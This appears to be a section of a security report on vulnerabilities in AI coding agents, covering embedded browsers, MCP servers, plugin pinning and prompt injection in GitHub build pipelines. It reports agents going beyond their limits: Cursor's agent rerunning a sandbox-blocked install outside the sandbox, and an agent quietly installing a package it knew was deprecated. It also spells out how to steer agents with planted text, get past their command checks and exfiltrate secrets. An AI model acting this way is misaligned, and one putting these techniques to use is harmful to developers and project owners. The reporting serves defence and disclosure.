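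### EMBRACE and the browsers inside assistants

Many assistants now contain a web browser, so that the agent can preview a site it is building or read documentation. Forever Security, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, published a study of five of these browsers on 29 October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, it tested three rules that ordinary browsers enforce:

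- A web page cannot run commands on the computer.
- A page opened from a file on the disk cannot read the user's other files.
- Only the browser decides what appears in the address bar.

Vendors had loosened these rules so the agent could preview local projects and see what was in a tab. One rule failed in each product. Forever calls the pattern EMBRACE, short for an embedded browser trusted like a real one.

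| Product | Rule that failed | What an attacker could do | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | No commands | Run a program after one press of Enter | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Address bar | Show a false address above a fake sign-in page | Fixed on 13 October, in version 1.1.29 |
| Claude Desktop | No reading of other files | Read files anywhere on the disk after one click | No confirmed fix |
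| Codex | No reading of other files | The same | Not fixed |
| VS Code | No reading of other files | The same | Not fixed |

The file-reading attack begins with a project that looks like an ordinary financial report. The developer asks the assistant to set it up, the assistant offers a link to a page in the project, and the developer clicks. The developer sees nothing happen, but the page can now read the disk and send what it finds to the attacker. On Forever's test machine, it collected login keys, npm credentials and files of stored passwords. VS Code and Claude Desktop limit a local page to its project folder, but the limit doesn't cover everything the page can start. Codex had no such limit. The model only supplies a link, as any helpful assistant would, and the developer has more reason to trust the link because it comes from the assistant.

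The Cursor attack relied more on the model. In *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, Cornelißen (2026) explains that Cursor's browser let any web page put content straight into the box where the user writes to the agent. A hostile page could show a harmless button with instructions hidden behind it. The agent turned the instructions into a command to install a package, and the user approved it with a single keypress. Cursor's sandbox blocked the installation. The agent then ran the command again outside the sandbox, although nothing on the page had told it to. Forever found that the attack depended on the model and didn't work every time.

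GitHub's mistake was much simpler. A page could report its own address to Copilot, and Copilot checked only that what it reported looked like a web address. Forever's page could therefore appear under the address of GitHub's real login page. The agent received the false address too, so asking it where the page came from wouldn't have helped.

The two open flaws still seem to be unfixed. Cornelißen found no fixes in the release notes of VS Code 1.144.0 or Codex 0.166.0, released on 28 and 29 October. OpenAI told the news site The Register that it knew about the problem and was working on a solution, but it is unclear whether it has finished. For VS Code, the highlights in Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.145* (4 November), *Visual Studio Code 1.146* (11 November) and *Visual Studio Code 1.149* (2 December) include no fix either. Highlights mostly describe new features, so Microsoft could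 have fixed the flaw without listing it there. However, it has little reason to fix the flaw, because it rejected Forever's report.

Users of either product can avoid the attack by opening local pages from other people's projects in an ordinary browser, which restricts those pages much more.

### Is the trust prompt the boundary?

Microsoft rejected the report because, in its view, VS Code's trust prompt already covers the risk. Anthropic gave the same reason for rejecting Forever's report on Claude Desktop, and it had rejected TrustFall on similar grounds. Anthropic holds that a user who chooses "Yes, I trust this folder" consents to the project's whole configuration. It therefore considers it a vulnerability in Claude Code if a project's code runs before the user answers, but intended behavior if the code runs afterwards.

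There are good arguments for this position. A developer who builds a project or runs its tests is running its author's code with or without an assistant. A clear rule also lets a vendor decide quickly which reports describe bugs. The MCP and API key flaws that Check Point reported both count as bugs under Anthropic's rule, and Anthropic fixed them.

Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the line there, but objects that the prompt doesn't explain what accepting it allows. A reasonable user would take "trust this folder" to be about the code inside it, and wouldn't expect a yes to start a program that can read everything else on the machine. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the EMBRACE research, told Help Net Security that an assistant is unusable in a project the user hasn't trusted, "so everyone just hits ‘Trust’", and that the prompt therefore gives no protection. He offers no figures on how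 often users refuse, and the prompt does protect those who do. But he has identified a real difference from older tools. A cautious developer used to be able to read a stranger's project without running any of it, while many people now open a project in an assistant to find out what it does.

The vendors haven't applied this standard consistently either. Anthropic published a security advisory for Check Point's hook in August 2025 and rewrote the prompt, although the hook ran after the researchers had clicked "Yes, proceed" and so was not a vulnerability by Anthropic's later reasoning. VS Code and Claude Desktop already try to confine a local page in their built-in browsers to its project folder, which would be pointless if trusting a folder meant giving it access to the whole disk. Anthropic also accepted a report of the same Claude Desktop flaw from Noma Security one day after Forever had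 filed its own.

The dispute came up again in July 2026 over approval prompts. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* describes research by the security company Wiz on symbolic links, which are files that redirect to other files. A project could contain a link with a harmless name that pointed to the list of keys allowed to log in to the developer's machine. When the developer asked the assistant to set up the project, the assistant followed the link and added the attacker's key to that list. In several products, the approval prompt showed only the harmless name.

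Amazon, Google and Cursor treated this as a vulnerability and fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report, saying that a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit is responsible for the decision. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, Claude Code's reasoning had identified the file as a link to its settings, but the approval prompt mentioned only an edit to "project settings.json", without showing where the link led. Anthropic later changed Claude Code to work out where a link leads, starting with version 2.1.173.

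## What goes wrong in the connectors and plugins that assistants load?

Developers who open only their own projects can still run a stranger's code, because the MCP servers, plugins and skills they choose to install are other people's software. An attacker can exploit the connection that installing them creates, or change the software after developers have accepted it.

### How a local MCP server starts

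MCP servers can be remote or local. For a remote server, the assistant's settings contain a web address. For a local one, they contain a command and its arguments, such as a command that downloads and runs a package. The assistant runs the command to start the server on the developer's machine, and the two exchange messages through the server's standard input and output, a method called STDIO. The assistant cannot tell in advance whether the command will start an MCP server or do something else.

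OX Security, which sells software security tools, argued in 2026 that this design is itself a vulnerability. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, OX's researchers began with GPT Researcher, an AI research tool that let users add a local MCP server by entering a command. When they entered an ordinary system command instead, GPT Researcher returned an error because no MCP server had started, but the command had already run on the host machine. The researchers first suspected LangChain, a toolkit that GPT Researcher uses, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's official MCP code.

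OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes four ways to get a hostile command into a product's MCP settings:

- Some AI tools let anyone who can reach their web interface add a server, without logging in.
- Other tools restrict which commands a user may enter, but the researchers found ways around the restrictions.
- Text planted where a coding agent will read it can lead the agent to change its own MCP settings, as in CurXecute.
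- An attacker can publish a hostile server in a marketplace and wait for people to install it. Nine of the 11 marketplaces that OX tried accepted its test server, while GitHub's managed registry blocked it.

OX puts the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly reachable servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. These figures mainly measure how far the code has spread, and many of those projects presumably never let a stranger choose the command. OX's tests are better evidence of the risk, because the researchers ran commands on six live services. They also listed flaws in ten products, nine of them critical, and only three of the ten had a patch when OX published.

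Anthropic declined to change the protocol. It told OX Security that this was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". LangChain and FastMCP, another MCP toolkit, also replied that the behaviour was by design, according to OX. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO, and left securing it to the developers who build on its code.

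That is a reasonable answer for a coding agent on the user's own machine, since a local server has to start somehow. It doesn't work for a hosted service like GPT Researcher, where a visitor enters a command that runs on someone else's machine. It also doesn't cover Windsurf, where OX found that planted text could cause a command to run without any action from the user. One can still argue that Windsurf, not MCP, should have asked the user before running the command.

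OX wanted Anthropic's code to start only servers declared in a manifest, or only commands on an approved list. But OX's researchers got around the approved list in Upsonic, an agent framework, through the arguments to npx and npm, which can fetch and run packages. Many legitimate MCP servers start through npx, so a usable list would have to include it. A stricter default would still have protected some projects whose developers had never thought about the problem.

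The permission argument also depends on users being able to see what they are permitting. Any web page can offer a link that adds an MCP server to VS Code after the user views a short preview and presses "Install". Oasis Security found that the preview showed only part of the server's configuration, which an attacker could exploit to run code with one click.

### A login address that runs a command

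A remote server looks safer, because its code runs on somebody else's computer. But it still sends data that the assistant has to handle, and a flaw in OpenCode shows how that can go wrong without any involvement from the model. Pillar Security, which found the flaw, disclosed it on 19 October 2026. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) describes how it worked:

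1. The developer adds a remote MCP server and starts the sign-in process.
2. The server supplies the address of its login page. This is normal under OAuth, the standard that lets people log in on a service's own site without giving their password to another program.
3. OpenCode hands the address to "open", a widely used software package that opens links in the browser.
4. On Windows, the package builds a command for PowerShell, the Windows command shell, and inserts the address without escaping it.
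5. If the server has hidden a command in the address, PowerShell runs it with the developer's own access.

This is the same kind of mistake as SQL injection, and escaping the address properly would have prevented it.

The flaw affected OpenCode versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 on Windows and on the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs inside Windows. It did not affect macOS or Linux, where OpenCode opened the browser without a shell. The usual precaution, checking that the address begins with "http" or "https", would not have stopped the attack, which used an ordinary HTTPS address. OpenCode's developers added that check in version 1.18.33, but the fix came from a newer version of the package.

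Pillar proposed a severity of 9.8 out of 10, which seems slightly high for an attack that requires the developer to start a sign-in. Poireault (2026) reports in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* that Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, considered malicious MCP servers outside its threat model and fixed the flaw without publishing an advisory.

Anomaly's position is weaker because control of a server can change. An attacker can break into an honest server, or buy its web domain after the owner lets it expire. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) covers another OX study, which found expired domains among 15,465 publicly listed MCP servers. Whoever registers one of those domains can answer requests from every assistant that still has the address in its settings.

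OpenCode's developers also had a precedent in JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), which described almost the same flaw that July (CVE-2025-6514, severity 9.6). Many assistants could then connect only to local MCP servers, and mcp-remote is a local program that relays messages between such an assistant and a remote server. It used the same package as OpenCode to open the login address. The flaw was worse than OpenCode's in one respect, because mcp-remote connected as soon as the assistant started, and a hostile server could then require a login. An attacker on the same local network could also exploit it if the developer had connected to a legitimate server over an unencrypted link. On Windows the attacker could run any command, while on macOS and Linux JFrog showed only that the attacker could start existing programs with little control over them. Version 0.1.16 fixed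 the flaw.

The same mistake then turned up in other products. In August 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58062* (2025) recorded it in openmcp-client, an add-on for VS Code. A month later, Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) showed that a malicious server could take over a computer in the same way through Claude Code or Gemini CLI. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* attributes the flaw to third-party packages used to open a browser, and notes that the equivalent tools built into programming languages, such as Python's, are generally safe.

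The Windows problem in the "open" package was reported in 2023 and eventually fixed in version 11, but OpenCode was still using an older release in September 2026. Pillar recommends that programs never pass an outsider's address through a shell. They can instead start the browser directly and supply the address as a separate argument.

### Servers that nobody maintains

Someone who tells a coding agent to "set up a GitHub MCP" leaves the choice of package to the agent. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports that the security company Glow found, in transcripts of real sessions, that the agent installed an old example server from Anthropic instead of the MCP server that GitHub maintains. The example server's maintainers had archived it in May 2025.

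Glow studied only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, so its research doesn't show how common such sessions are. In 98% of them, the agent had apparently taken the name from its training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the old package. Glow saw this with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In one session, the agent looked up the package, read that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

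Glow found four serious flaws in the archived servers. The worst could turn a prompt injection into remote code execution. The maintainers said they would not release a fix because they no longer support the code. Scanners have little to find because the flaws have no CVEs and the servers don't appear in a project's list of dependencies. The deprecated packages have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, though downloads can come from automated jobs as well as new users. Glow had seen no attacks using the flaws.

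The packages are hard to withdraw. npm lets an owner delete a package only if they are its sole owner, no other public package depends on it, and it had fewer than 300 downloads in the previous week. The old GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in a week. A deprecation notice wouldn't stop npx from installing the packages. Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow thinks fixing the packages themselves is the only remedy for people who keep using them. Harness makers could refuse deprecated servers, but all of them would have to do it.

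### Tool poisoning

A server that starts correctly and has no bugs can still carry an attack in the text it sends. When an assistant connects, the server sends a list of its tools with a description of each, and the harness puts these descriptions in the prompt so that the model knows what it can call. Tool poisoning is a form of prompt injection that hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. The model may read these instructions in every session, even when it never uses the tool.

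The tool's results can carry hostile text too, even when the server's operator is honest. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) gives the example of ContextCrush. A developer using Cursor asks for help with some code, and the agent looks up a library in Context7, a documentation service for coding agents. An attacker has planted instructions in that library's entry, and the agent follows them, copying private files from the developer's machine into a GitHub issue that the attacker controls.

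ContextCrush needs all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Noma Security examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills and found that half of the servers that could send data out also had the other two parts.

Reviewing a server once gives limited protection. As Red Hat points out in a guide to securing Claude Code plugins, the operator of a remote server can change what it returns without changing the code of the plugin that connects to it, so no reviewer sees the change. Local servers have a similar problem if the developer's settings specify the "latest" version, because the assistant then fetches the publisher's newest release each time it loads the server.

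### What a plugin can do

Skills and plugins put a stranger's instructions or programs directly on the user's machine. According to Red Hat, a Claude Code plugin can contain skills, hooks, MCP server settings, prompts that the user can call, and scripts that run without the model and with the user's full permissions.

None of this runs in a sandbox, and the user agrees to all of it by installing the plugin. Code-checking tools can examine the scripts but are of little use on a skill, which is ordinary prose. Red Hat recommends careful human review for skills.

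A harmless plugin can also give other people's text a new route to the model. Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace, reads rule files from the project folder and passes them to the model through a channel the model trusts. Pluto Security planted instructions in these files, worded as ordinary project conventions. In all five attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 leaked secrets from the machine. Anthropic closed the report as working as designed, the same position it took on TrustFall.

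The security company AIR tested how hard it is to get people to install a malicious skill by building a fake one, putting it in a popular marketplace and promoting it with an Instagram advertisement. The skill only collected the user's email address. By AIR's count it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, and every skill scanner the company tried had rated it safe, according to The Hacker News (2026). This was arguably a hard test for the scanners, because many legitimate products also collect email addresses.

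An attacker can also take over a skill that people already use, and CraftedSignal (2026) outlines one way to do it. If a skill's author renames their GitHub account, the old name becomes available. An attacker can register it and create a project at the old address, and marketplaces that still point there will deliver the attacker's files. CraftedSignal reports 121 vulnerable skills in seven repositories.

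AIR, which calls such takeovers SkillJacking, reported a larger figure of 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* describes SkillJacking both as an attack AIR demonstrated and as hijackings AIR found, so it is unclear how many hijackings were the work of criminals.

Noma argues that skills resist this kind of swap because they are usually static files that users must update by hand. This protects existing users only until they update, and it doesn't protect new users. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers have added credential-stealing code to cloned skills after releasing them.

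### Plugin4Shell

The standard defence against a later swap is commit pinning. Git identifies each saved version of a project, called a commit, by a hash, a 40-character string calculated from its contents. Any change to the files produces a different hash, so a marketplace can review a plugin once and list it with the hash of the reviewed version. Agents that install the plugin should then get exactly the reviewed files, even if its author or an attacker later changes the repository.

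Four major coding agents didn't enforce this. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, which Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman published on 17 September 2026, describes a way to deliver different code while the pin still appears to hold. In Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, the problem came from the way git looks up names. A branch is a named line of development within a project, and git allows almost any name for one, including 40 characters that look like a hash. If the same string is both a branch name and the hash of a commit, git chooses the branch without raising an error. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains how an attacker can use this:

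1. The marketplace reviews a version of the plugin and pins its hash.
2. Whoever controls the plugin's repository creates a branch with that hash as its name, puts different code in it and makes it the default branch.
3. An agent downloads the repository and tells git to switch to the pinned hash.
4. Git switches to the branch instead, so the attacker's code is now on the disk.
5. The agent reports a clean installation at the pinned commit.

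The agent reported success because its request to git had succeeded. It never checked which commit git had delivered.

The bug is zero-click for people who have already installed the plugin, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeats the same switch. When the marketplace moves its pin to a newer reviewed version, an attacker who has named a branch after the new hash can replace the code for everyone who has the plugin.

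Gemini CLI had a different flaw with the same result. It fetched the correct commit, then switched to it using one of git's temporary labels. A branch with the same name could take the label's place, in which case the correct code never reached the disk.

The repair is one extra check. After switching, the agent looks up the commit that is really on the disk and stops unless its hash matches the pin. AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told the vendors in June. They responded quite differently:

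| Agent | Response, as of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring the product and will not fix it |

Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to Antigravity, its newer agent. Antigravity doesn't have the pinning system that the attack defeats, so it lacks the protection that pinning provides.

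GitHub responded that its site doesn't allow branches or tags that imitate commit hashes. This is correct, and it rules out the branch attack for any plugin hosted on GitHub. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports the reply from AIR's researchers that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. Bitbucket, another code-hosting site, and git servers that companies run themselves allow such names. A marketplace could accept only plugins from hosts that forbid hash-like names, but this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and would still leave Gemini CLI's users exposed.

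GitHub's rule makes AIR's claim of "millions of agents affected" look too broad. That figure reflects how many people use these products, but the number at risk from the branch attack depends on how many have a plugin from outside GitHub. AIR also sells a marketplace and a filter for add-ons, which it says were not affected. Its description of Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem is hard to accept because mcp-remote and OX's marketplace test came earlier. The flaw is still real, and it exposed users who had followed the recommended practice.

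Many plugins aren't pinned, so an attacker who takes one over can change its code without having to bypass a pin. Red Hat wrote in August that Claude Code's marketplace offered no pinning by content hash, and that users who reinstall a plugin get whatever is on its default branch at that moment. AIR describes marketplaces that do pin. Both accounts can be true if pinning is optional for whoever runs a marketplace.

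### How many add-ons are malicious?

OX's largest survey, *Plug and Pray*, covered 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reported on it in November. The components came from npm, its Python equivalent PyPI, MCP servers and skills. OX flagged some of them as suspicious and classified what it found:

| Finding | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged skills |
|---|---|---|
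| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

In addition, 44% of the flagged skills told the agent to send data out.

These are shares of only the components that OX flagged, so they don't mean that a quarter of all skills contain a prompt injection. The report in Infosecurity Magazine doesn't state what share of the 542,207 components was flagged, so readers can't work out from these figures how likely a given add-on is to be malicious. The figures do suggest that attackers who publish skills rely mostly on the skills' text, which conventional scanners handle worst.

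Commit pinning would have two other limits even if every agent enforced it properly. OX found that 67% of the MCP servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where an outsider can't check which code is running, so an assistant has no commit to verify. It also found that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. Pinning keeps an add-on at the version that was reviewed, so it protects users only if the reviewer would have caught an add-on that was malicious from the start.

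## What changes when the assistant runs unattended in a build pipeline?

When a coding agent runs in a build pipeline, an outsider can often reach it by opening a bug report, which starts the agent. An add-on, by contrast, reaches an agent only after somebody installs it.

The cases below all involve GitHub, and most involve its pipeline service, GitHub Actions. A project keeps files called workflows. Each one names an event, such as a new issue, and the steps to run when it happens. The steps run on a temporary server called the runner. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each publish a ready-made step, called an action, that runs their agent on the runner. Projects use these actions to label new issues, find duplicates and review code.

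Much of what protects a developer at a desk is missing on a build runner. An attacker who opens an issue or pull request on a public project decides when the agent starts and what it reads. Nobody is there to answer approval prompts, so the workflow has to approve tools in advance. The runner usually holds the model's API key and a token for changing the project, and it may also hold keys for publishing releases. The agent's comments and many of its logs are public, so it can leak a password by quoting it in a comment. This gives it the third part of Willison's trifecta, a way to send data out.

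Microsoft (2026) attributes the problem to running agents, whose next step may depend on a stranger's wording, on GitHub Actions, which was designed for jobs that do the same thing every time, such as running tests. In an attack Microsoft describes, planted text led a bot to propose an invisible addition to a project's documentation. If a maintainer had accepted the change, the page would have run the attacker's code in visitors' browsers and stolen their login sessions.

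By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows that run on a pull request from a fork (an outsider's own copy of the project), according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. But project owners can choose a different trigger that supplies the secrets, and this protection doesn't cover workflows that start when someone opens an issue.

### Comment and Control

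The security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, tested the same kind of prompt injection attack on agents from three vendors. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* identifies the agents as Claude Code Security Review, Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent. Guan called the attack Comment and Control, after "command and control", the usual term for the servers criminals use to direct hijacked computers. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, the attack uses GitHub for this purpose, so the attacker needs no server.

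Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security problems. The attack on it goes like this:

1. The attacker opens a pull request and writes an instruction in its title.
2. The workflow starts, and the agent reads the title along with the code it has to review.
3. The model follows the instruction and collects a secret from the runner.
4. The agent posts the secret as a comment on the pull request, where the attacker reads it.

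In Guan's test, the comment contained the action's own Anthropic API key.

Gemini CLI Action puts an issue's title, text and comments into the agent's prompt. ThreatCluster's copy of Guan's post describes an issue with an injection in its title, followed by increasingly strong injections until the agent published its Gemini API key. Google paid a bounty of $1,337.

Copilot Agent was the hardest target. When a user assigns it an issue, it writes a pull request by itself. On top of the model's training and the instructions in its prompt, GitHub had added three protections that don't depend on the model. One filters secrets out of the agent's environment, another scans for text that looks like a key, and a firewall limits which addresses the agent can reach. Guan reported bypassing all three. The firewall was unlikely to stop this attack, since an agent that writes pull requests has to be able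 to write to GitHub.

### The GitHub App that anyone could create

By default, only users with write access to a project can start Claude Code Action, Anthropic's general-purpose action. This should keep strangers' issues away from the agent. In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026), a researcher at the security company GMO Flatt Security, reports a gap in that check.

The code let through any account whose name ended in "[bot]". GitHub gives such names to GitHub Apps, which are programs that act on GitHub under their own identity. Anyone can create an app and install it on their own project, and GitHub then lets that app open issues on any public project. Anthropic's developers had apparently assumed that only apps installed by a project's administrators could act on it.

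The action runs in two modes. In tag mode, someone mentions @claude in an issue or comment, and a further check confirms that this account belongs to a person. In agent mode, the project's owner writes the prompt in advance, and this mode had no such check. Anthropic used agent mode to sort the issues on Claude Code's own project, so an attack could run as follows:

1. The attacker creates a GitHub App and uses it to open an issue on Anthropic's project.
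2. The issue's text looks like an error message. Claude concludes that it has failed to read the issue and tries to recover by running the commands in the text.
3. Those commands read the environment variables, the named values in which the runner keeps its secrets. They use only simple file-reading commands, which Claude Code approves automatically.
4. Claude writes the values into the issue, using a tool that the workflow had approved for updating issues.
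5. Among them are the credentials with which the workflow proves its identity to Anthropic's servers. The attacker presents these and receives a token that can change the project's code.

Claude Code Action's own repository ran a similar workflow. An attacker who changed the code there would have reached every project that loads the action. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by refusing GitHub Apps by default.

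The next day RyotaK reported a second way in that needed no app. A setting lets people without write access start the workflow. Anthropic called the setting risky in its documentation and recommended it only for workflows with very limited permissions, such as editing issues. Anthropic's official example for sorting issues turned it on for everyone, and many projects had copied the example.

Permission to edit issues was enough for an attacker to take over the whole project. The attacker could open an issue that got Claude to include the workflow's GitHub token in its job summary, which GitHub displayed publicly. The attacker could then wait for a trusted user to open an issue mentioning @claude, and use the token to edit that issue before Claude read it. Claude Code Action would check that a trusted user had opened the issue, and Claude would then read the attacker's text in a workflow with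 much stronger credentials.

Anthropic turned the public summary off by default and made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow starts. It also began removing secrets from the environment of programs Claude starts. RyotaK kept finding bypasses until April. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 and paid $4,800 in total. The fixes are in version 1.0.94 of the action.

RyotaK still advises against letting strangers start the workflow, and had by June reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Other researchers kept finding gaps too:

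- Tenable (2026) found that the action approved every MCP server a project defined, so the settings file in a stranger's pull request could start a program on the runner once a privileged user triggered the action.
- Microsoft found that Anthropic had removed secrets from what shell commands could see but not from what Claude's file-reading tool could open. trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials* lists Claude Code 2.1.128 as the fix.
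- CodeAnt AI found a later flaw in version 1.0.185 of the action, in workflows that start when someone adds a label to an issue. The action checked that this person had write access, and it ignored comments written after the label. To find the label's time, however, it looked up the newest use of the same label, whoever had added it. A later use could therefore let in comments written after the permission check.

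### Novee and the three rounds with Anthropic

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security, who builds AI agents that test systems for weaknesses, gave the most complete account of how such gaps arise. He attacked the projects in which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop their own agents, using the vendors' default settings. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that no vendor could therefore blame a customer's mistake.

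In his detailed notes on the talk, Ben Arent describes three rounds of attacks on Claude Code Action in tag mode. Claude has to save its work in this mode, so Anthropic had approved some git commands in advance, including "git push", which sends saved changes to another copy of the project. Anthropic knew the risk of approving shell commands for an agent that reads strangers' text, and it ran every command through 23 checks, many of which looked for punctuation that makes a shell run a hidden second command.

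Meged stopped looking for punctuation that the checks had missed and read git's manual. Git push has an option that names the program to start at the receiving end, in case it is in an unusual place. If the receiving end is the same folder on the same machine, git starts the named program there through a shell. The command begins with the approved words "git push" and contains no suspicious punctuation.

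According to Adversa AI, the text got past the checks because the checking code deleted anything in single quotes before inspecting a command. This is a reasonable shortcut for one shell, which treats quoted text as plain data. But the shell passed that data to git, which passed it to a second shell, which ran it. The checks therefore examined an option with nothing after it, while git received the name of a program.

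The demonstration began with a public issue that contained the injection and mentioned @claude. Triggering the assistant this way should have required write access, but RyotaK had found that Anthropic's projects waived the requirement in some workflows. By the end, Meged had run commands on the runner and taken the GitHub token, the Anthropic API key and every other secret in the workflow.

Anthropic responded by removing git push and most other shell commands from the action, leaving mainly tools for reading and searching files inside the project folder, with no network access. Meged then turned to Claude Code itself, which has a list of more than 40 commands that it treats as read-only and runs without asking. A separate, shorter list specified which commands were confined to the project folder. The usual command for printing a file was on both lists, but a less common one, which prints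 the lines in reverse order, was only on the first. That command could therefore print a system file without a prompt, although Claude Code blocked the usual one from doing so.

Anthropic replied to this report that the folder limit was outside its threat model and had never been a security barrier, but that it would be interested in a way to steal data. Meged used the reversed printing to read the runner's secrets, and found that an option in Claude Code Action copied the result of every tool call to the job's summary page, so the secrets appeared there without any further work. Anthropic fixed that leak but did not change the file reading.

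Meged could now read secrets but had no obvious way to get them out. He used WebFetch, a tool Claude Code has by default for reading web pages. It needs permission to visit an unfamiliar site, but not to visit about 98 approved ones, so that agents can look up documentation. One of these was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish an AI model. He couldn't send a file there, but Hugging Face counts each request for a model's configuration file as a download and shows the total publicly.

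Meged therefore created 64 models, one for each character that could appear in the secret. The planted text told Claude to request the model that stood for the secret's first character, which raised that model's counter and revealed the character to Meged. Repeating this step revealed the rest of the secret. Each request carries just six bits ($\log_2 64 = 6$), but a 100-character key needs only 100 requests, and each looks like an agent reading about a model.

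This last flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-54316. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) attributes it to Anthropic's approval of the whole Hugging Face site, including pages that attackers control. A project's restrictions on Claude's tools didn't apply to these requests either. The flaw affected every version from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163, which fixed it. The same trick would presumably work on any other approved site that lets strangers publish pages and shows visitor counts.

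The official severity is 6.5 out of 10, or 6.0 under the newer scoring system that OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) uses. Both scores assume that the victim has to act, which lowers them. That assumption is reasonable for a developer at a desk, who has to point Claude at the hostile text, but it fits a pipeline poorly if an issue filed by the attacker starts the agent.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) quotes Meged on why the bypasses continued: "The patch itself would tell us where the boundary had moved". He says each fix closed the hole it was meant to close, and he doesn't think the fixes were lazy. Anthropic paid a bounty every round, but he objects that paying for bypasses one at a time lets a vendor treat each report as separate and finished when the design behind them hasn't changed. Anthropic could answer that its fixes removed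 whole categories of tool, which is why the last attack had to spell out a password through download counters.

Many of the problems arise when an approval that was sound for one purpose is then used for another. Printing a file, for example, is harmless until the output goes to a public page. Meged proposes checking again when a later step uses the result.

### The same handoff at Google and OpenAI

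Google's action approves every tool call automatically, and Google used it to sort each new issue on the Gemini CLI project. The developers had tried to keep secrets from the agent by running it as a separate process without the secrets in its environment. The parent process still had them, and on that runner the agent could read its parent's environment. A list of permitted commands should have prevented this, but Gemini CLI checked the list only when it set up its tools, not when a command ran.

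A stranger could therefore gain the ability to change Gemini CLI's code by opening one issue. Google rated the flaw 10.0. It also changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when no user is present. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes this as a breaking change. Meged prefers this response to Anthropic's because Google's advisory described the problem as one of trust.

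OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues was more careful and ran Codex twice. The first run read the stranger's issue and classified it under strict instructions. Ordinary code checked that the classification was valid, and then a second run, which held a GitHub token, applied the label. But both runs used the same project folder, and Codex loads AGENTS.md from that folder as instructions. Text in the issue could lead the first run to write an AGENTS.md file, which the second run would then follow. The check still passed because the classification was valid. OpenAI split the work into two jobs with separate copies of the project. Underhill reports the researchers' warning that other organisations with several agent runs in one folder may still be exposed.

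### The Codex branch name

In December 2025, the identity security company BeyondTrust reported a flaw to OpenAI that, unlike all of Meged's attacks, did not need a model to follow planted text at any point. It affected Codex tasks that run in a container, an isolated environment on a server. Codex downloads the user's project from GitHub into the container using a short-lived GitHub token (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds*, 2026).

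A request to start a Codex task includes the name of the branch to work on, and Codex put that name into a shell command without checking or escaping it. An attacker could therefore create a branch whose name contained a command. When Codex started a task on that branch, the shell ran the command, which could send the GitHub token to the attacker. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026) describes how Unicode characters that look like ordinary spaces could hide the extra text from a user who might otherwise notice the odd branch name.

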